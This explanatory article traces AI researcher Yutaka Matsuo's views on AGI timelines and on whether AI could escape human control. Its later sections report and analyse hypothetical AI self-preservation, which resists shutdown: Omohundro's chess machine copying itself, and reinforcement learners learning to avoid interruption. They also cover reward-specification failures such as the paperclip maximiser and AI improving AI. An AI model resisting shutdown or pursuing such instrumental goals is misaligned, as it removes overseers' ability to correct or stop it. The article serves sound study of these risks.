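# Yutaka Matsuo's views on AGI, superintelligence and catastrophic AI risk

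## Who Yutaka Matsuo is and what the debate is about

Yutaka Matsuo (born 1975) is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tokyo and chairs the expert panel that advises the Japanese government on AI strategy. In 2015 he published a popular book, *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Humans?"), and he has continued to speak about the subject, mostly in Japanese. The debate is about whether machines will match or exceed people at intellectual work in general, and whether people could still control them if they did.

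### From web mining to deep learning

Matsuo received his doctorate in Tokyo in 2002, worked at a state research institute and spent time at Stanford as a visiting researcher. He returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007 and became a full professor in 2019, according to the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory's profile *Yutaka Matsuo*. He first specialised in web mining, which means extracting patterns from large numbers of web pages. From 2013 he chaired the web mining track of the field's international conference, according to his slides for a July 2016 lecture, *人工知能は人間を超えるか*, which have the same title as his book.

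Most of those slides concern deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks that learn the relevant features of data. A feature is a property that a program uses to tell things apart. Matsuo's example is a program that has to distinguish cats, dogs and wolves. A programmer might write that round eyes mean a cat, narrow eyes with drooping ears a dog, and narrow eyes with pointed ears a wolf, but these rules would misclassify a dog with pointed ears. Matsuo argued that there will always be exceptions, however carefully people choose the features, and he called this the one great problem of all earlier AI. In a 2012 image-recognition contest, a deep learning system got about 16 percent of its answers wrong, while the best rivals, which used features people had developed by hand over years, got about 26 percent wrong.

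He became an advocate for deep learning as well as a researcher. In his slides for the government's tax commission, *IT・AIの進化と地方再生* ("Advances in IT and AI, and regional revival"), Matsuo (2022) recalled that he had been stressing the importance of deep learning since 2014 and complained that national research funding had never concentrated on it enough. By February 2021 his laboratory had taught more than 6,000 students and working people, and its members and graduates had started a number of companies. He is an engineer who wants the technology used, which is useful context for his views on its dangers.

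### The posts he holds

In 2014 Matsuo became chair of the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), an academic society. When his book came out, he was therefore responsible within the society for considering how AI might affect people. Since 2017 he has headed the Japan Deep Learning Association, which promotes the use of deep learning in industry. In June 2019 (SoftBank Group, *Biography*, 2024) he joined the board of SoftBank Group, the technology investment company, as an outside director. That seat is a possible interest to consider when weighing his priorities.

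Matsuo's government role grew with the arrival of ChatGPT and similar systems. Matsuo (2024) writes in *生成AIの動向と日本の展望* ("Trends in generative AI and Japan's prospects") that he became chair of the AI Strategy Council in 2023. The Cabinet Office's member list, *AI戦略会議 構成員名簿*, also lists him as chair of the eight-member council and includes Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on the government side for the first meeting. In a communications ministry chart, *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, officials undertook to carry the council's conclusions into the national innovation strategy, the government's economic policy guidelines and international rule-making.

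A new body, the AI strategy expert panel, held its first meeting on 19 September 2025, with Matsuo again as chair. According to the minutes, all eight members of the 2023 council attended (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要*, 2025), so the panel looks like the council's de facto successor. Matsuo was still chair at the sixth meeting on 26 June 2026 (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要*, 2026).

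He holds several other posts in 2026:

- He remains an outside director of SoftBank. The company listed him as an independent member of its board on 24 June, in SoftBank Group's *Personnel Change and Formation of Board Directors, Audit & Supervisory Board Members* (2026).
- He belongs to the communications ministry's council on the "AI network society", whose membership as of 7 August appears in the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2026).
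- In February the UN General Assembly appointed him to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years. The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, and is to assess the technology's opportunities, risks and effects, as the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory (2026) reported.
- The laboratory also lists an outside directorship at Panasonic Holdings, the chair of Tokyo's AI strategy council, and seats on national panels for growth strategy and, since 2026, national security.

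Matsuo held the JSAI ethics post around the time of the book. He left it out of his 2022 and 2024 slide biographies, and the laboratory's current profile doesn't list it either.

### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit (*Full Transcript*, 2017), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher who worked with Matsuo in 2013, emphasized that AGI can solve problems its designers did not anticipate. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it was not AGI because it could only play chess.

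Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI. It means a system far more capable than any human in almost every intellectual field. People often conflate the two, as Yamakawa did in the same interview when he added that one can also think of AGI as AI that exceeds human intelligence. The distinction is useful because a system that could do everything office workers do, as well as a typical office worker does it, would be general but far from superintelligent.

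Self-improving AI is the supposed route from AGI to superintelligence. A system that can do all human intellectual work can do AI research, so it might design a better system, which designs a better one in turn. The singularity is the predicted point after which technology advances too fast for people to follow, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to about 2045. In *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか* ("What happens when AI surpasses humanity?"), a 2015 article in the Japanese trade magazine Dentsu-ho, Yamakawa explained that the singularity, in the simple sense, is the moment when the cycle of self-improvement starts. He expected it to be an era of several years, or even a decade or more, because people working with AI would speed up research well before AI could do without them. These claims are separate, so someone can expect AGI but doubt that it will redesign itself, or expect self-improvement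 but doubt that it will accelerate uncontrollably.

Unlike the terms so far, existential risk implies harm. It is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which makes it the extreme case of catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale. Yamakawa warned his American interviewer that a literal Japanese translation, "survival risk", has different nuances and may not get the meaning across. He explained that people who carry bamboo spears in a large field cannot wipe each other out, but if they hold bombs in a very small room, any one of them can kill everybody.

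In that picture the machines don't need aims of their own. Loss of control is a different worry, that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Yamakawa borrowed an example from the American researcher Steve Omohundro. A machine whose only goal is to win at chess may copy itself across the internet, because it cannot win if someone switches it off. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal.

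How capable an AI system is therefore doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A general system might do every kind of office work and still stop when told to, while a narrow one might kill people. In 2015, the technology writer Masakazu Kobayashi pointed to missiles that would soon pick their own targets. People can also lose control of a system without catastrophe, as when trading programs crash a stock market for a few minutes.

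### The Japanese debate of 2014 and 2015

Shogi, a relative of chess, had made the question vivid in Japan. From 2010 the internet company Dwango staged matches between programs and professional players, and the professionals increasingly lost. Yamakawa said the programs reached the level of the top players in 2014. When Dentsu-ho interviewed him in August 2015, the magazine could assume its readers remembered that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates had called AI a great threat to humanity. A Japanese computing journal also titled a special issue "Thirty years to the singularity?", counting from 2015 to Kurzweil's date of 2045.

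That same month, the Tokyo policy institute NIRA published *人工知能の近未来* (2015) ("The near future of AI"), a pamphlet that gives a good cross-section of opinion. Reiko Kanda, who introduced it, described an international argument over 2045 in which optimists saw the start of a new era and pessimists the end of humankind. She found most of her five experts fairly calm, but their reasons were quite different.

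Noriko Arai, a mathematician, directed a project to get a program through the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. After two years of mock tests, it scored at about the average for human candidates. Arai still did not believe that such programs would ever make better rational judgements than people, because she saw deep learning as a kind of statistics that could not capture meaning. She worried instead about office jobs. Osamu Sakura, who studies science and society, thought it likely that AI would overtake people. He saw no reason to assume it would be hostile, since cars and aeroplanes had overtaken human bodies long ago, but he feared that a trivial slip might cause a great accident. Masahiko Tsukamoto, an engineer of wearable computers, was the least calm. He felt that AI was close to passing human ability and might by some chance turn malicious, and he wanted people to wear their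 computers partly to keep AI under the command of human brains.

Matsuo, the fifth, saw AI as a tool of human society and wrote mostly about how Japan could win the industrial race. The pamphlet shows that doubt about an AI takeover was common among Japanese experts in 2015, and that experts could hold it without sharing Arai's doubts about the technology.

Matsuo did not share those doubts. In the summer of 2013 he, Yamakawa and Yuuji Ichisugi, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, began to discuss whether progress in deep learning and neuroscience had made a brain-like AI possible. By the end of the year the talks had become the Whole Brain Architecture study group, which held its first open seminar on 19 December 2013. Dwango's chairman, Nobuo Kawakami, came to the third meeting, and in October 2014 the company opened an AI laboratory headed by Yamakawa.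 By 2017 the study group had more than 4,300 participants on Facebook.

The group wanted to build AGI using the brain as a rough plan, with existing machine-learning methods standing in for parts of the brain and connected as those parts are. Yamakawa thought deep learning could partly explain about half the functions of the neocortex. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, would correspond to the basal ganglia. The architecture joining the pieces still had to be worked out. Yamakawa led the non-profit that grew out of the group, so its later statements on AGI and safety are better evidence of his thinking than of Matsuo's. But Matsuo did not find the goal of human-like general intelligence absurd, whatever he came to think about the danger. He helped start the effort two years before his book, when, by Yamakawa's account, few companies took the goal seriously.

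### What his statements are worth as evidence

Matsuo's views are recorded in several forms, some more reliable than others. His 2015 book is the most reliable, because he wrote it under his own name and had room to argue step by step. But it simplifies for general readers, and it reflects his opinion from before AI had beaten a top professional at Go.

Lecture slides are harder to interpret because they give Matsuo's own words in note form, without what he said aloud. They are decent evidence for what he included, such as a date or a forecast, but poor evidence about his views on topics he left out. The July 2016 slides have the book's question as their title, but none of the 26 discusses the singularity or loss of control, and the last ones are about reviving Japanese manufacturing. The omission could reflect indifference, but it may equally reflect the audience, just as he spoke mainly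 about regional industry to the tax commission in 2022.

Matsuo was willing to accept the wording of a paper he signed jointly with others in 2016, though he may not have chosen it. Much the same is true of the conclusions of the bodies he chairs, because they are collective. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, as António Guterres announced in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, but a report by 40 people does not show what any one of them thinks.

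Interviews and discussions are valuable because Matsuo answers direct questions in them, but someone else chooses the questions and usually edits the answers. For the NIRA pamphlet, the social scientist Shumpei Kumon interviewed him and an editor reduced the conversation to a few paragraphs. Qualifications tend to be the first thing cut in such editing. At an online round table in April 2024, Japan Spotlight's *AIは、人間の敵か味方か* (2024) ("Is AI humanity's enemy or its friend?"), the moderator, Masakazu Toyoda, opened with lost jobs, election disinformation and war before Matsuo spoke. A view that Matsuo set out at length in the book and repeated years later to a different audience is probably his considered one. A striking line from a single edited interview may also reflect his considered view, but it needs support from other sources.

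## Whether and when Matsuo expects AI to surpass people

Matsuo has argued since at least 2015 that computers can reach human-level intelligence, and by 2020 he was arguing that they can go beyond it. He has been far less willing to say when. The closest thing to a timetable in his slides is a six-step chart ending in 2030, and AI has since progressed in a different order.

### The argument from the removed obstacle

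Matsuo starts from the view that the brain processes information. In *人工知能の未来* ("The future of AI"), his slides for a June 2015 seminar at a government-affiliated economics institute, he described the brain as basically electrical signals plus chemical changes. If thinking is information processing, he reasoned, a program must be able to do it. He knew of dissenters such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who traces consciousness to quantum effects in tiny tubes in the brain. But he thought that an ordinary, scientifically minded person had no particular reason to call AI impossible.

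In his July 2016 slides, Matsuo addressed why, if a computer can be intelligent, about sixty years of research had failed to make one so. He argued that researchers had thought they could do it, but there was a reason they couldn't. That reason was now gone, so they ought to return to what he called the initial hypothesis.

This was because people had to choose the features, as in his example of the cats, dogs and wolves. Matsuo thought two famous puzzles of AI research came from the same weakness.

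One is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant. Matsuo retold a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to fetch a battery from a room. The battery is on a wagon with a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon and the bomb explodes. Its designers make a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still considering the wheels and the colour of the walls. A third robot, told to ignore irrelevant effects, never enters the room because it has thousands of them to find and ignore.

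The other puzzle is symbol grounding, or connecting a word to the thing it stands for. Someone who knows horses and stripes, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise a zebra at first sight, but a computer that has only the words won't. Matsuo argued that in both puzzles the machine could not form its own concepts from data, so people had to supply them.

Deep learning changed that. One of its building blocks in the 2015 slides is the auto-encoder, a network that learns to output exactly what it received. Matsuo borrowed a comparison with handing a shopkeeper a 10,000-yen note and getting a 10,000-yen note back. The exercise is useful because the hidden layer in the middle has to hold a compressed version of the picture, and the network can rebuild the picture only if the compression keeps what matters. These compressed descriptions are called features. When engineers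 stack many layers, later ones build on earlier ones. In a 2012 Google experiment with YouTube images, the lower layers picked up lines and dots, and the upper layers human faces and cats.

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratory of the broadcaster NHK, had already proposed a network of this kind around 1980. Matsuo attributed the delay to a lack of computing power, since good accuracy required dozens of graphics processors running in parallel for days or months.

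His main evidence is a table of error rates in image recognition. The winner of the annual ImageNet contest got 25.7 percent of its answers wrong in 2011. Deep learning brought that down to 16.4 percent in 2012, and to 11.7 and 6.7 percent in the next two years. By December 2015 a Microsoft system had reached 3.6 percent, against a human score of 5.1 percent, which came from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy. Matsuo also pointed to Go, where people in the field had expected humans to stay ahead of programs for another ten years. Programs still played at amateur level in 2015. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one, and Matsuo attributed this to deep learning's ability to recognise positions on the board.

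These results are good evidence that machines can learn better features than people can design, but weaker evidence that features were the only thing missing, which the argument depends on. A sceptic such as Noriko Arai could have accepted every number in the table and still doubted that conclusion. Matsuo was fairly careful on this point, writing that researchers should adopt the hypothesis again, which is a reason to try but falls short of a proof.

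### Six steps from pictures to language

If features were the obstacle, the way to make progress is to learn them from increasingly rich data. Matsuo described six steps for doing this and listed practical uses for each.

| Step | What the computer learns from | Uses he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Pictures | Medical diagnosis from images, advertising |
| Several senses | Video and sensor data | Security, monitoring, marketing |
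| Robot action | Its own actions together with what it observes | Self-driving vehicles, logistics, construction, farming |
| Interaction | Trial and error in the outside world | Care work, cooking, cleaning |
| Symbol grounding | Words tied to features it already has | Translation, online sales abroad |
| Knowledge from language | Large amounts of grounded text | Education, secretarial work, support for office workers |

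The chart's time axis is marked at 2007, 2014, 2020, 2025 and 2030, as in the June 2015 version. The chart is better evidence for the order in which Matsuo expected the steps than for the year of any one step. Translation is the only step he also dated in words, elsewhere in the 2016 slides. He expected automatic translation with real understanding in "10 to 15 years", followed by a question mark, which means between 2026 and 2031.

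Matsuo's 2015 slides use the English sentence "He saw a woman in the garden with a telescope" to show what he meant by understanding. Either the man or the woman could have the telescope. A person assumes that the man is looking through it, because that is more likely than a woman standing in a garden holding one. A translator has to know this to get the Japanese right, and Matsuo thought that nobody could enter all such knowledge into a computer by hand.

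Matsuo based this order on a theory of how minds develop. In *Will AI surpass human intelligence?*, an English version of the lecture, he wrote that the technology would progress as a child does, through "recognition, action, and language". He argued that dogs and cats see and move skilfully without language, so a robot should do the same once it can recognise things. Language comes later because words need something to refer to. He sketched a translator that would turn a Japanese sentence into a picture and then describe the picture in English. He listed abstract concepts as an unsolved problem for this design, but had no doubt that some visual mechanism underlies language. The order also informed his advice that Japan concentrate on robots and machines.

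### How the forecast held up

Language came first, as Matsuo recorded in *人工知能の活用と未来* ("The uses and future of AI"), a later set of slides. They chart scores on GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. From 2018, accuracy rose by about 25 percent in two years and passed the human score of 87.1. In February 2023, Matsuo was showing audiences a system that could hold a natural conversation and turn a few notes into a polite business email in Japanese.

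Matsuo reported the clearest test in his slides of 17 April 2025, *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* ("The latest trends in AI and the development of its ecosystem"). Two language models sat that year's entrance examination for the University of Tokyo's Science III course, the hardest in the country to enter. Teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku marked the papers, including the written answers. Both models passed, with OpenAI's o1 scoring 374 out of 550 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scoring 369, against a pass mark of 368.7.

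In the same slides, his examples of existing robots were a humanoid that danced with an American influencer and a four-legged machine on wheels that could jump and carry a person. He listed robots that do housework and care for patients among the applications still to come. Systems for education and office work, which he had placed at the end of the chart, were therefore in use before the domestic robots he had placed in the middle.

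Whether the translation forecast came true depends on what counts as understanding. If a system understands a sentence when it can translate it correctly and explain who is probably holding the telescope, chatbots met that standard several years before 2026. But good translation is not enough to show understanding if words must be based on experience of seeing and acting.

Matsuo was wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities, but his main argument, that they would advance once they could learn features for themselves, was right. They learned features directly from text, without first learning to handle objects. He had underestimated how far deep learning could go with words alone.

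### Intelligence beyond the human kind

OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and by the end of the year Matsuo had to explain why language systems worked so well without bodies. On 10 December he gave a seminar on *相対化する知性* ("Relativising intelligence"), a book he co-wrote. He wrote in his slides that current language processing was not the real thing. Such a system picks up that the words "apple" and "fruit" often occur together, but it doesn't know what an apple is. He concluded optimistically that if a system that understands so little can reach human accuracy with enough data and a large enough network, one that works by the right mechanism should completely surpass it.

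He described that mechanism as a building with two floors. The lower is an "animal OS", the loop of perceiving and moving that people share with other animals. It contains a world model, an internal simulation that predicts upcoming sensory input. The upper is a "language app" that handles words and numbers. In people, the app can also drive the animal OS, as when someone hears a sentence and imagines the scene. Neural translation had the language app but no animal OS. Matsuo expected true machine translation once researchers connected the two properly, which he thought might happen in the near future.

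This revises the 2016 theory and makes it harder to test. In 2016 translation was Matsuo's example of what a machine could do once it understood language. In 2020 he accepted that translation systems already matched or beat people, but he still denied that they understood language. It isn't obvious what a text-only system could have done after that to change his mind.

The last chapter he presented, "AI that surpasses humans", contains his most direct case for intelligence above the human level. He drew human intelligence as one part of the set of all possible intelligence, then gave several reasons to think machines could occupy other parts.

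Matsuo thought human intelligence could not be separated from its original purpose of keeping bodies alive, although intelligence as such should work for any purpose. People also understand only systems they can describe with a few parameters, or adjustable numbers, whereas deep learning makes usable models with tens or hundreds of millions of them, as in AlphaGo or robots that grasp objects. Biological hardware stores information poorly, and even a fast talker transmits far less than a wifi connection. The human animal OS learned in three-dimensional space, and Matsuo suggested that one trained in more dimensions would make more things intuitive.

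This makes it plausible that abilities far above human level are possible, but it doesn't establish that any one system would be superintelligent. AlphaGo, for example, is superhuman at Go but can't do anything else. The slides also don't include a date for any of these developments.

Sixteen months later, in Matsuo Lab slides from April 2022, he was more guarded about the systems of the day. AI was improving rapidly, he wrote, but had definite limits. It was very strong at a single uniform task with plenty of data, but bad at learning tasks that contain other tasks, such as driving, or a conversation in which the system also has to get some work done. He attributed this weakness to the way deep learning then worked. That explanation fits poorly with his earlier claim that hand-made features had been the one great problem. He expected a much wider range of innovation once researchers overcame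 the weakness, and he thought several more leaps were possible.

### After ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Matsuo called the scaling law extremely important in his slides of 17 February 2023, *AIの進化と日本の戦略* ("The evolution of AI and Japan's strategy"). The scaling law is the finding that accuracy keeps rising as developers add data, computing power and parameters. Matsuo summarized it as bigger models performing better, and cited GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and the race among large technology companies to build bigger models.

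Matsuo's emphasis had moved from finding the right mechanism to building at the right size, but he doesn't seem to have stopped looking for the mechanism. In April 2025 his laboratory still listed world models, brain-inspired intelligence and robotics among its research themes, alongside large language models.

By then AI was beginning to overcome one of the limits he had described in 2022. Matsuo now presented AI agents, which carry out a task on their own by working through its subtasks. His examples included OpenAI's Deep Research, which gathers material from the internet and writes a detailed report in five to ten minutes. He named agents and robots as the two areas where applications would grow, and wrote that people expected them to advance the automation of both mental and physical work. Fully automating both would amount to more than AGI, but he predicted only that automation would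 advance. He also discussed Manus, a Chinese product, and noted that "first general-purpose AI agent" was its makers' own description.

### Whether he has given a date

In his slides from 2015, 2016, 2020 and April 2025, Matsuo doesn't define AGI or give a year for AGI or superintelligence. The closest he comes to a definition is in June 2015, when he described the aim of the Whole Brain Architecture group as human-level AI and AI that surpasses people. In the same slides he took a negative view of the singularity, arguing that a human is intelligence plus life and that life is extremely hard to create.

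His 2015 forecast about jobs indirectly suggests when he expected AI to surpass people. Over the following five to fifteen years, he expected most monitoring work to disappear, while creative work and judgements based on data analysis stayed with people. After 2030, he expected AI to do more and more, but people would still run companies and do some of the work that calls for broad judgement. Yet he also called deep learning a technology that could replace all white-collar labour. He seems to have thought machines could eventually do everything an office worker does, but not until well after 2030.

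But he also believed that people like to deal with people. Cafés survive although vending machines sell coffee, so a job may stay human long after a machine could do it. Even so, his expectations seem to have shifted. In April 2025 he listed agents that analyse a company's finances and propose a strategy, which is close to the kind of judgement he had expected to remain with people through the 2020s.

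Two newspaper pieces may contain something more definite. In January 2025 he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* for the business daily Nikkei, according to Matsuo Lab's *Book Review “Singularity is Closer” by Ray Kurzweil*, dated the 29th in the lab's news list. The Nikkei also published an interview with him that August, according to the lab's *Nikkei Newspaper published an interview with Prof. Matsuo* (2025). Neither announcement includes a forecast, and reviewing Kurzweil's book doesn't mean he agrees with it.

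Many others do give dates. AIST's *AGIとは？* (2026) ("What is AGI?"), an explainer from the national research institute where Matsuo once worked, cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the view that AGI could arrive within five to ten years at the earliest. It warns that such speakers rarely make clear what kind of system they mean, so a forecast can also serve as marketing.

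Some forecasts give much earlier dates. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Matsuo's 2030 is the end of a chart about computers that acquire knowledge from language, which he drew before anyone had built a large language model, so it is not comparable with Legg's estimate.

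## Whether Matsuo thinks AI could escape human control

In 2015 and 2016 Matsuo did not think AI could escape human control. He told several audiences that it was unrealistic to expect AI to attack people, although he also expected machines to reach human-level intelligence. He argued that AI pursues goals that people set, that the wish to survive comes from evolution and not from intelligence, and that nobody knew how to build an AI that improves itself. His later views are much harder to establish.

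### AI as a tool of society

In an interview for NIRA's August 2015 pamphlet, Matsuo concluded that people would use AI as a tool and that AI would never end up using people. He described AI as one component of human society, with an inherent "subsystem" character. He said people set a goal and AI finds a good way to reach it.

In *人工知能の未来* ("The future of AI"), slides Matsuo prepared for the communications ministry around January 2016, he wrote that the better AI gets at finding ways to achieve goals, the more it matters which goals people give it. He therefore expected philosophy, law and political science to become more important.

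The strongest objection is that a system can acquire instrumental goals while pursuing a goal that someone else set. Omohundro's chess machine, for example, copies itself only to reach the goal its owner gave it. People are also an unpredictable factor in any long plan, so a capable enough system would have a reason to limit their influence if it put its assigned goal ahead of the people who chose it.

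One of Matsuo's own lectures contains a harmless example of an intermediate goal that nobody set. In *加速する人工知能の進化と産業・社会への影響* ("The accelerating evolution of AI and its effects on industry and society"), a lecture to business people on 7 November 2016, he described a DeepMind program that learned an arcade game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. The programmers gave it the screen image and made the score its reward, but did not define the ball or the paddle. With practice, it began to open a passage at the edge of the wall, because a ball that gets behind the wall scores heavily.

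In the same lecture he warned companies that they would have to give up wanting to understand everything a trained machine does. He said that nobody fully understands how a human truck driver drives either. Without that understanding, it is harder to be sure that a machine is pursuing the goal its makers intended.

Making a hole in a wall is very different from resisting shutdown. The game program had no information beyond its screen, so it could not have inferred that it had an off switch. Matsuo presented being a tool as part of what AI is, whatever its level, though a defender could reasonably argue that every system of 2016 was a tool in his sense. But the agents he described in April 2025 routinely choose intermediate steps.

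In these statements, Matsuo comes closest to a reply when he says in the November 2016 lecture that setting the goal is extremely important. Setting the goal carefully helps avoid a bad one, but it doesn't help much against instrumental goals, because staying switched on is useful for achieving good goals too.

### Intelligence without the drive to survive

The ministry slides contain a fuller argument, under the heading "Will AI attack humans?". Matsuo started from the formula he had used in June 2015, that a human is intelligence plus life. Intelligence is the ability to solve a problem once someone has supplied the goal. Living things have goals of their own, such as preserving themselves, reproducing and protecting their companions, because those that lacked these goals died out. Humans pursue these goals with very high intelligence, so intelligence and life always appear together in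 us, but making a machine more intelligent does not make it alive.

From this he inferred that AI is by nature a subsystem of society. In the NIRA interview he asserted the claim about tools without argument, but here he reached it as a conclusion. By November 2016 he was firm on the underlying point, saying it was impossible for AI to pass a certain level and suddenly start to have the desires of a living thing.

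This seems right as an answer to the version of the fear shown in films. A chess program doesn't start to mind losing as it gets better at chess, and there is no obvious reason why better image recognition should produce ambition or a fear of death.

But the argument about instrumental goals doesn't depend on any such desire. A machine might avoid being switched off because it couldn't finish its task otherwise, even if it didn't value survival as an end in itself, as animals evolved to do. Matsuo's argument rules out only the evolved drive to survive, and someone trying to switch the machine off would face the same behaviour from either cause.

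Matsuo considered that someone might deliberately give an AI life-like drives, but wrote that they would be very superficial and weak. The slides give no reason for this. How strongly a trained system protects itself would presumably depend on how much its training rewards self-protection. A military drone rewarded for returning intact could learn to avoid danger very well, without any evolutionary history. Developers also select among programs, keeping those that do well and discarding the rest. What this selection favours depends on what they measure, so a survival drive may not appear, but Matsuo's claim that it would be weak seems to be a guess.

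In the slides, Matsuo also asked whether people may build AI that appears to have a mind, and whether such a program would be sad when someone stopped it. He raised this as one of several ethical questions for society to discuss, but it also matters for control, because people might hesitate to stop a program that seemed to suffer, even if it had no drive to survive.

### What the ethics committee accepted in 2016

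The most careful treatment that carries Matsuo's name is a joint paper, *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial intelligence and ethics"), by Matsuo, Nishida, Hori and colleagues. It set out the position of the JSAI ethics committee in the society's journal in September 2016. Its nine authors, with Matsuo listed first, include a science-fiction novelist and a science writer as well as AI researchers. A footnote describes the content as the committee's nearly agreed view, expressed jointly, so any given sentence may not be Matsuo's own.

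The committee began by attributing people's fear of AI largely to Hollywood, but it also thought the fear natural, since intelligence gives humans their advantage over other animals. It noted that machines had surpassed people at calculation long ago, and that the internet had since far surpassed them in quantity of knowledge.

Most of the experts in the committee's discussions rejected the idea of risk from AI itself. The authors placed them among irritated colleagues abroad. Toby Walsh, who edited a leading AI journal, had given a talk entitled "Singularity may never be near". Andrew Ng, then head of research at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two leading deep learning researchers, had complained in 2015 that people were confusing intelligence with traits that humans owe to evolution, such as the desire to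 survive or to dominate. That is very close to Matsuo's distinction between intelligence and life. (Bengio has since warned of machines with their own "preservation goals", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported.)

The committee then qualified all this. It granted that nobody can easily declare the risk to be zero, because that would mean proving a negative. It said experts find it hard to see the worry as realistic "at the present stage of technology", which leaves room for a different answer later. It also conceded that experts have previously misjudged what a technology could do, so people should take the risk seriously. Matsuo's own lectures and slides from that year are less cautious.

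The committee also discussed research on how things might go wrong. It was lukewarm about a paper by Federico Pistono on how to build a malevolent AI, which it thought was playing to the gallery a little. It took more seriously a 2016 analysis by a Google team led by Dario Amodei, who now runs the US AI company Anthropic. That analysis sorts accidental harm by its cause:

- The designer specifies the wrong objective. The system may then damage something the objective left out, or find a cheap trick that scores well without doing what the designer wanted.
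- The designer knows the right objective, but checking results against it is expensive, so the system has to extrapolate from few examples.
- The objective is formally correct, but the data or the model is inadequate. The system may explore recklessly, or judge badly in situations its training never covered.

In a footnote, the committee equated the first kind of accident, the Google team's harmful side effects, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser". In this scenario, an AI with the goal of producing as many paper clips as possible ends up using people as raw material.

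The committee also singled out DeepMind research that newspapers had reported as an emergency stop button for AI. If a program loses reward when its operator interrupts it during reinforcement learning, it may learn to avoid being interrupted, just as it learns anything else. The researchers were working on a method to prevent this. The committee judged that both pieces of research could convince even specialists that dangerous things might really happen.

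This concession weakens Matsuo's case more than the committee acknowledged. A program that learns to avoid interruption behaves in the way he attributed to life, though it isn't alive and has no ancestors. In the paperclip scenario, a machine kills people while pursuing a goal they gave it. Either example shows that setting a machine's goal doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control of it.

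The committee's position was still coherent, because it treated these cases as design faults that engineers can study and correct, and doubted only that AI would evolve beyond human control. But a capable system with a faulty objective might also resist people trying to correct the fault, a case the committee didn't discuss. It did mention an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, with more than 8,000 signatures, that listed verification, validity, security and control as four requirements for robust AI.

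By September 2016 Matsuo had put his name to a paper that treated one mechanism for losing control of AI as possible, but probably not a realistic danger at the time. In the November lecture he gave the simple version again and left the mechanism out. He may have done so only because the lecture was mainly about tomatoes, kitchens and construction sites, and he reached the subject near the end.

### AI that creates AI

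Matsuo told NIRA in 2015 that the singularity scenario in which "AI creates AI" was hard to imagine, even if AI surpassed the human brain. He gives no reason in the published interview, but the 2016 committee gave one. It said that self-modifying intelligence was the common theme of the alarming books by Kurzweil, Bostrom and the television producer James Barrat, and that nobody had found a workable way to build it with existing technology.

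The 2015 claim is stronger because it is supposed to hold however capable AI becomes. The committee's claim was about the technology of 2016 and would stop being true once somebody found a way.

The stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with Matsuo's own expectations. A December 2015 version of his chart, included in his ministry slides, adds further steps to the six he usually showed. Their results include automatic programming, scientific discovery and a Nobel prize won by AI. Much of AI research consists of programming and scientific discovery, so it is hard to see why a machine that could do both at that level would be unable to work on AI.

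Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues gave a partial answer in a footnote. They accepted that programs could already show a kind of creativity, such as painting in the style of Picasso, but said that an intelligence able to redesign itself would need a very different level of creativity. That was a fair comment on the image generators of 2016, but it would be odd to say it about a machine with a Nobel prize.

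Later events bear on this premise. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In a report the same month, *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* ("'AI will become uncontrollable': developers begin to brake"), TV Asahi's New York bureau chief said that heads of AI companies had begun to talk about slowing down because AI was improving AI.

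A share of 26 percent is not yet an explosion. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. With a share of 90 percent, it would be ten times as fast. This rough calculation doesn't capture AI's full contribution, since the people who lead the rest of the work may also use it, but it shows why the work that still needs people matters so much.

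The committee's version of the premise is therefore out of date. Developers now know how to build AI that helps design better AI. Matsuo's 2015 version holds only if "AI creates AI" means a cycle that runs without people, and even that no longer looks hard to imagine. In The Guardian's *Ultimate Risk: AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said humanity will have to choose by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. Kaplan thought this could set off a beneficial "intelligence explosion" or be the moment when people lose control.

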